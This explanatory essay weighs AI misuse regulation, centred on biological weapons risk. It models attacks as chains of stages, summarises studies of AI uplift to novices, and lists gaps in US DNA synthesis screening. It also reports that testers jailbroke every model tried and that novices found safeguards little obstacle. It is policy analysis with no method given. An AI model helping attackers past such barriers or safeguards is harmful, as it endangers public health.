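Narayanan and Kapoor object that such rules restrict companies because of crimes other people might commit. They cite a 1995 American bill whose first draft would have criminalized publishing bomb-making instructions online, and the government's long attempt to restrict encryption. Officials later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

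If assurance means proof that no jailbreak exists, no capable model could pass, since the UK institute's testers have broken every system they have tried. A more workable rule would require a safety case in which the developer could count outside defenses as well as its own safeguards. Companies whose models add little to what attackers can already do could easily meet this requirement.

### Which kinds of misuse people can repair

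These disagreements shrink once one asks which misuse is at issue.

| Misuse | What people can repair afterward | Whether the harm spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud and scams | Many payments, if the victim notices soon enough | No |
| Ransomware | Files, from backups | Sometimes, between unpatched machines |
| Theft of secrets | Passwords, but not the secrecy | No |
| Attack on a hospital or power grid | The service, but not any deaths | Sometimes, between connected systems |
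| Chemical weapon | Contaminated buildings, but not deaths | No |
| Pandemic pathogen | Little, and no deaths | Yes, from person to person |

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. Nobody can undo a murder, but governments don't ask kitchen knife makers to prove that no customer will commit one. A pandemic pathogen differs because its harm keeps growing after the attacker stops and has no obvious limit. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to almost 15 million additional deaths in 2020 and 2021.

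Fraud and most hacking fit the commercial pattern, so developers can reasonably release a model, watch for abuse and repair the safeguards. Attacks on hospitals and power grids fall between these cases and a pandemic weapon. Operators can usually restore service, and can limit deaths by keeping manual controls and spare equipment. The case for assurance before release is much stronger for a pandemic weapon, provided that a model's help would be decisive.

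### From an answer to an epidemic

A model's answer is only an early step in a biological attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a chain of stages that runs from an idea, through getting the materials, to delivery. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If, for illustration, there were five stages with a 20% chance at each, one attacker in 3,125 would succeed.

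Long chains protect people, but an AI model can help an attacker at more than one stage. If it doubled the chance of success at a single stage, about one attacker in 1,560 would succeed, compared with one in 195 if it doubled the chance at four. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that the protein-design model could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain, though the paper acknowledges that this judgment is subjective.

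Alternative routes also make an attack harder to stop. Suppose there are three independent ways to get a pathogen, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 49%. If the authorities block one of them completely, that chance falls only to 36%. To be sure of stopping the attack, they have to close every route through at least one stage of it.

The best evidence on the laboratory stages is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the others had only the internet.

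| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept human cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants also had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its main result is therefore compatible with a considerable effect.

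For work done at a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Most of the novices with AI said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

Researchers disagree about how long the laboratory will remain a barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that hands-on skill is still a substantial obstacle. But it also cites an analysis arguing that people overestimate this obstacle and that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus. It also describes an experiment in which a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Once a machine does the handling,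 a model can supply skill that used to take months of practice.

Newer models have had less demanding tests. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and nobody checked in a laboratory whether the plans would work. Reflection says the results are not statistically significant. The models that Hong and colleagues tested were more than a year old by then, so their result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

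The other stages are harder to block in practice than in principle. On November 5, 2026, the US government made it compulsory for the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen both customers and orders. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, quotes several American experts on the rule's gaps. The rule doesn't cover privately funded buyers, foreign suppliers serving foreign customers or the DNA-making machines that laboratories already own. The agency responsible has no guaranteed money for the work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the rules to other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects some foreign suppliers to screen as well for access to the American market, and notes similar plans in Britain, the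 EU and New Zealand.

Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Even if 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a given order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random still has a 28% chance of getting through, so the charity also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

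If an attacker succeeds at every stage, vaccines, protective equipment and hospital capacity can still reduce deaths. They are the nearest thing to a backup, and they also help against natural epidemics. But they work slowly. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast.

A biological attack can thus still be stopped after a model has answered, which weakens the case for demanding proof about the model alone. There is still a case for some assurance about the model, because the later barriers are incomplete and improve slowly. The American screening rules will take up to 340 days to take full effect and Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030, while the best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading hosted ones by three to seven months.
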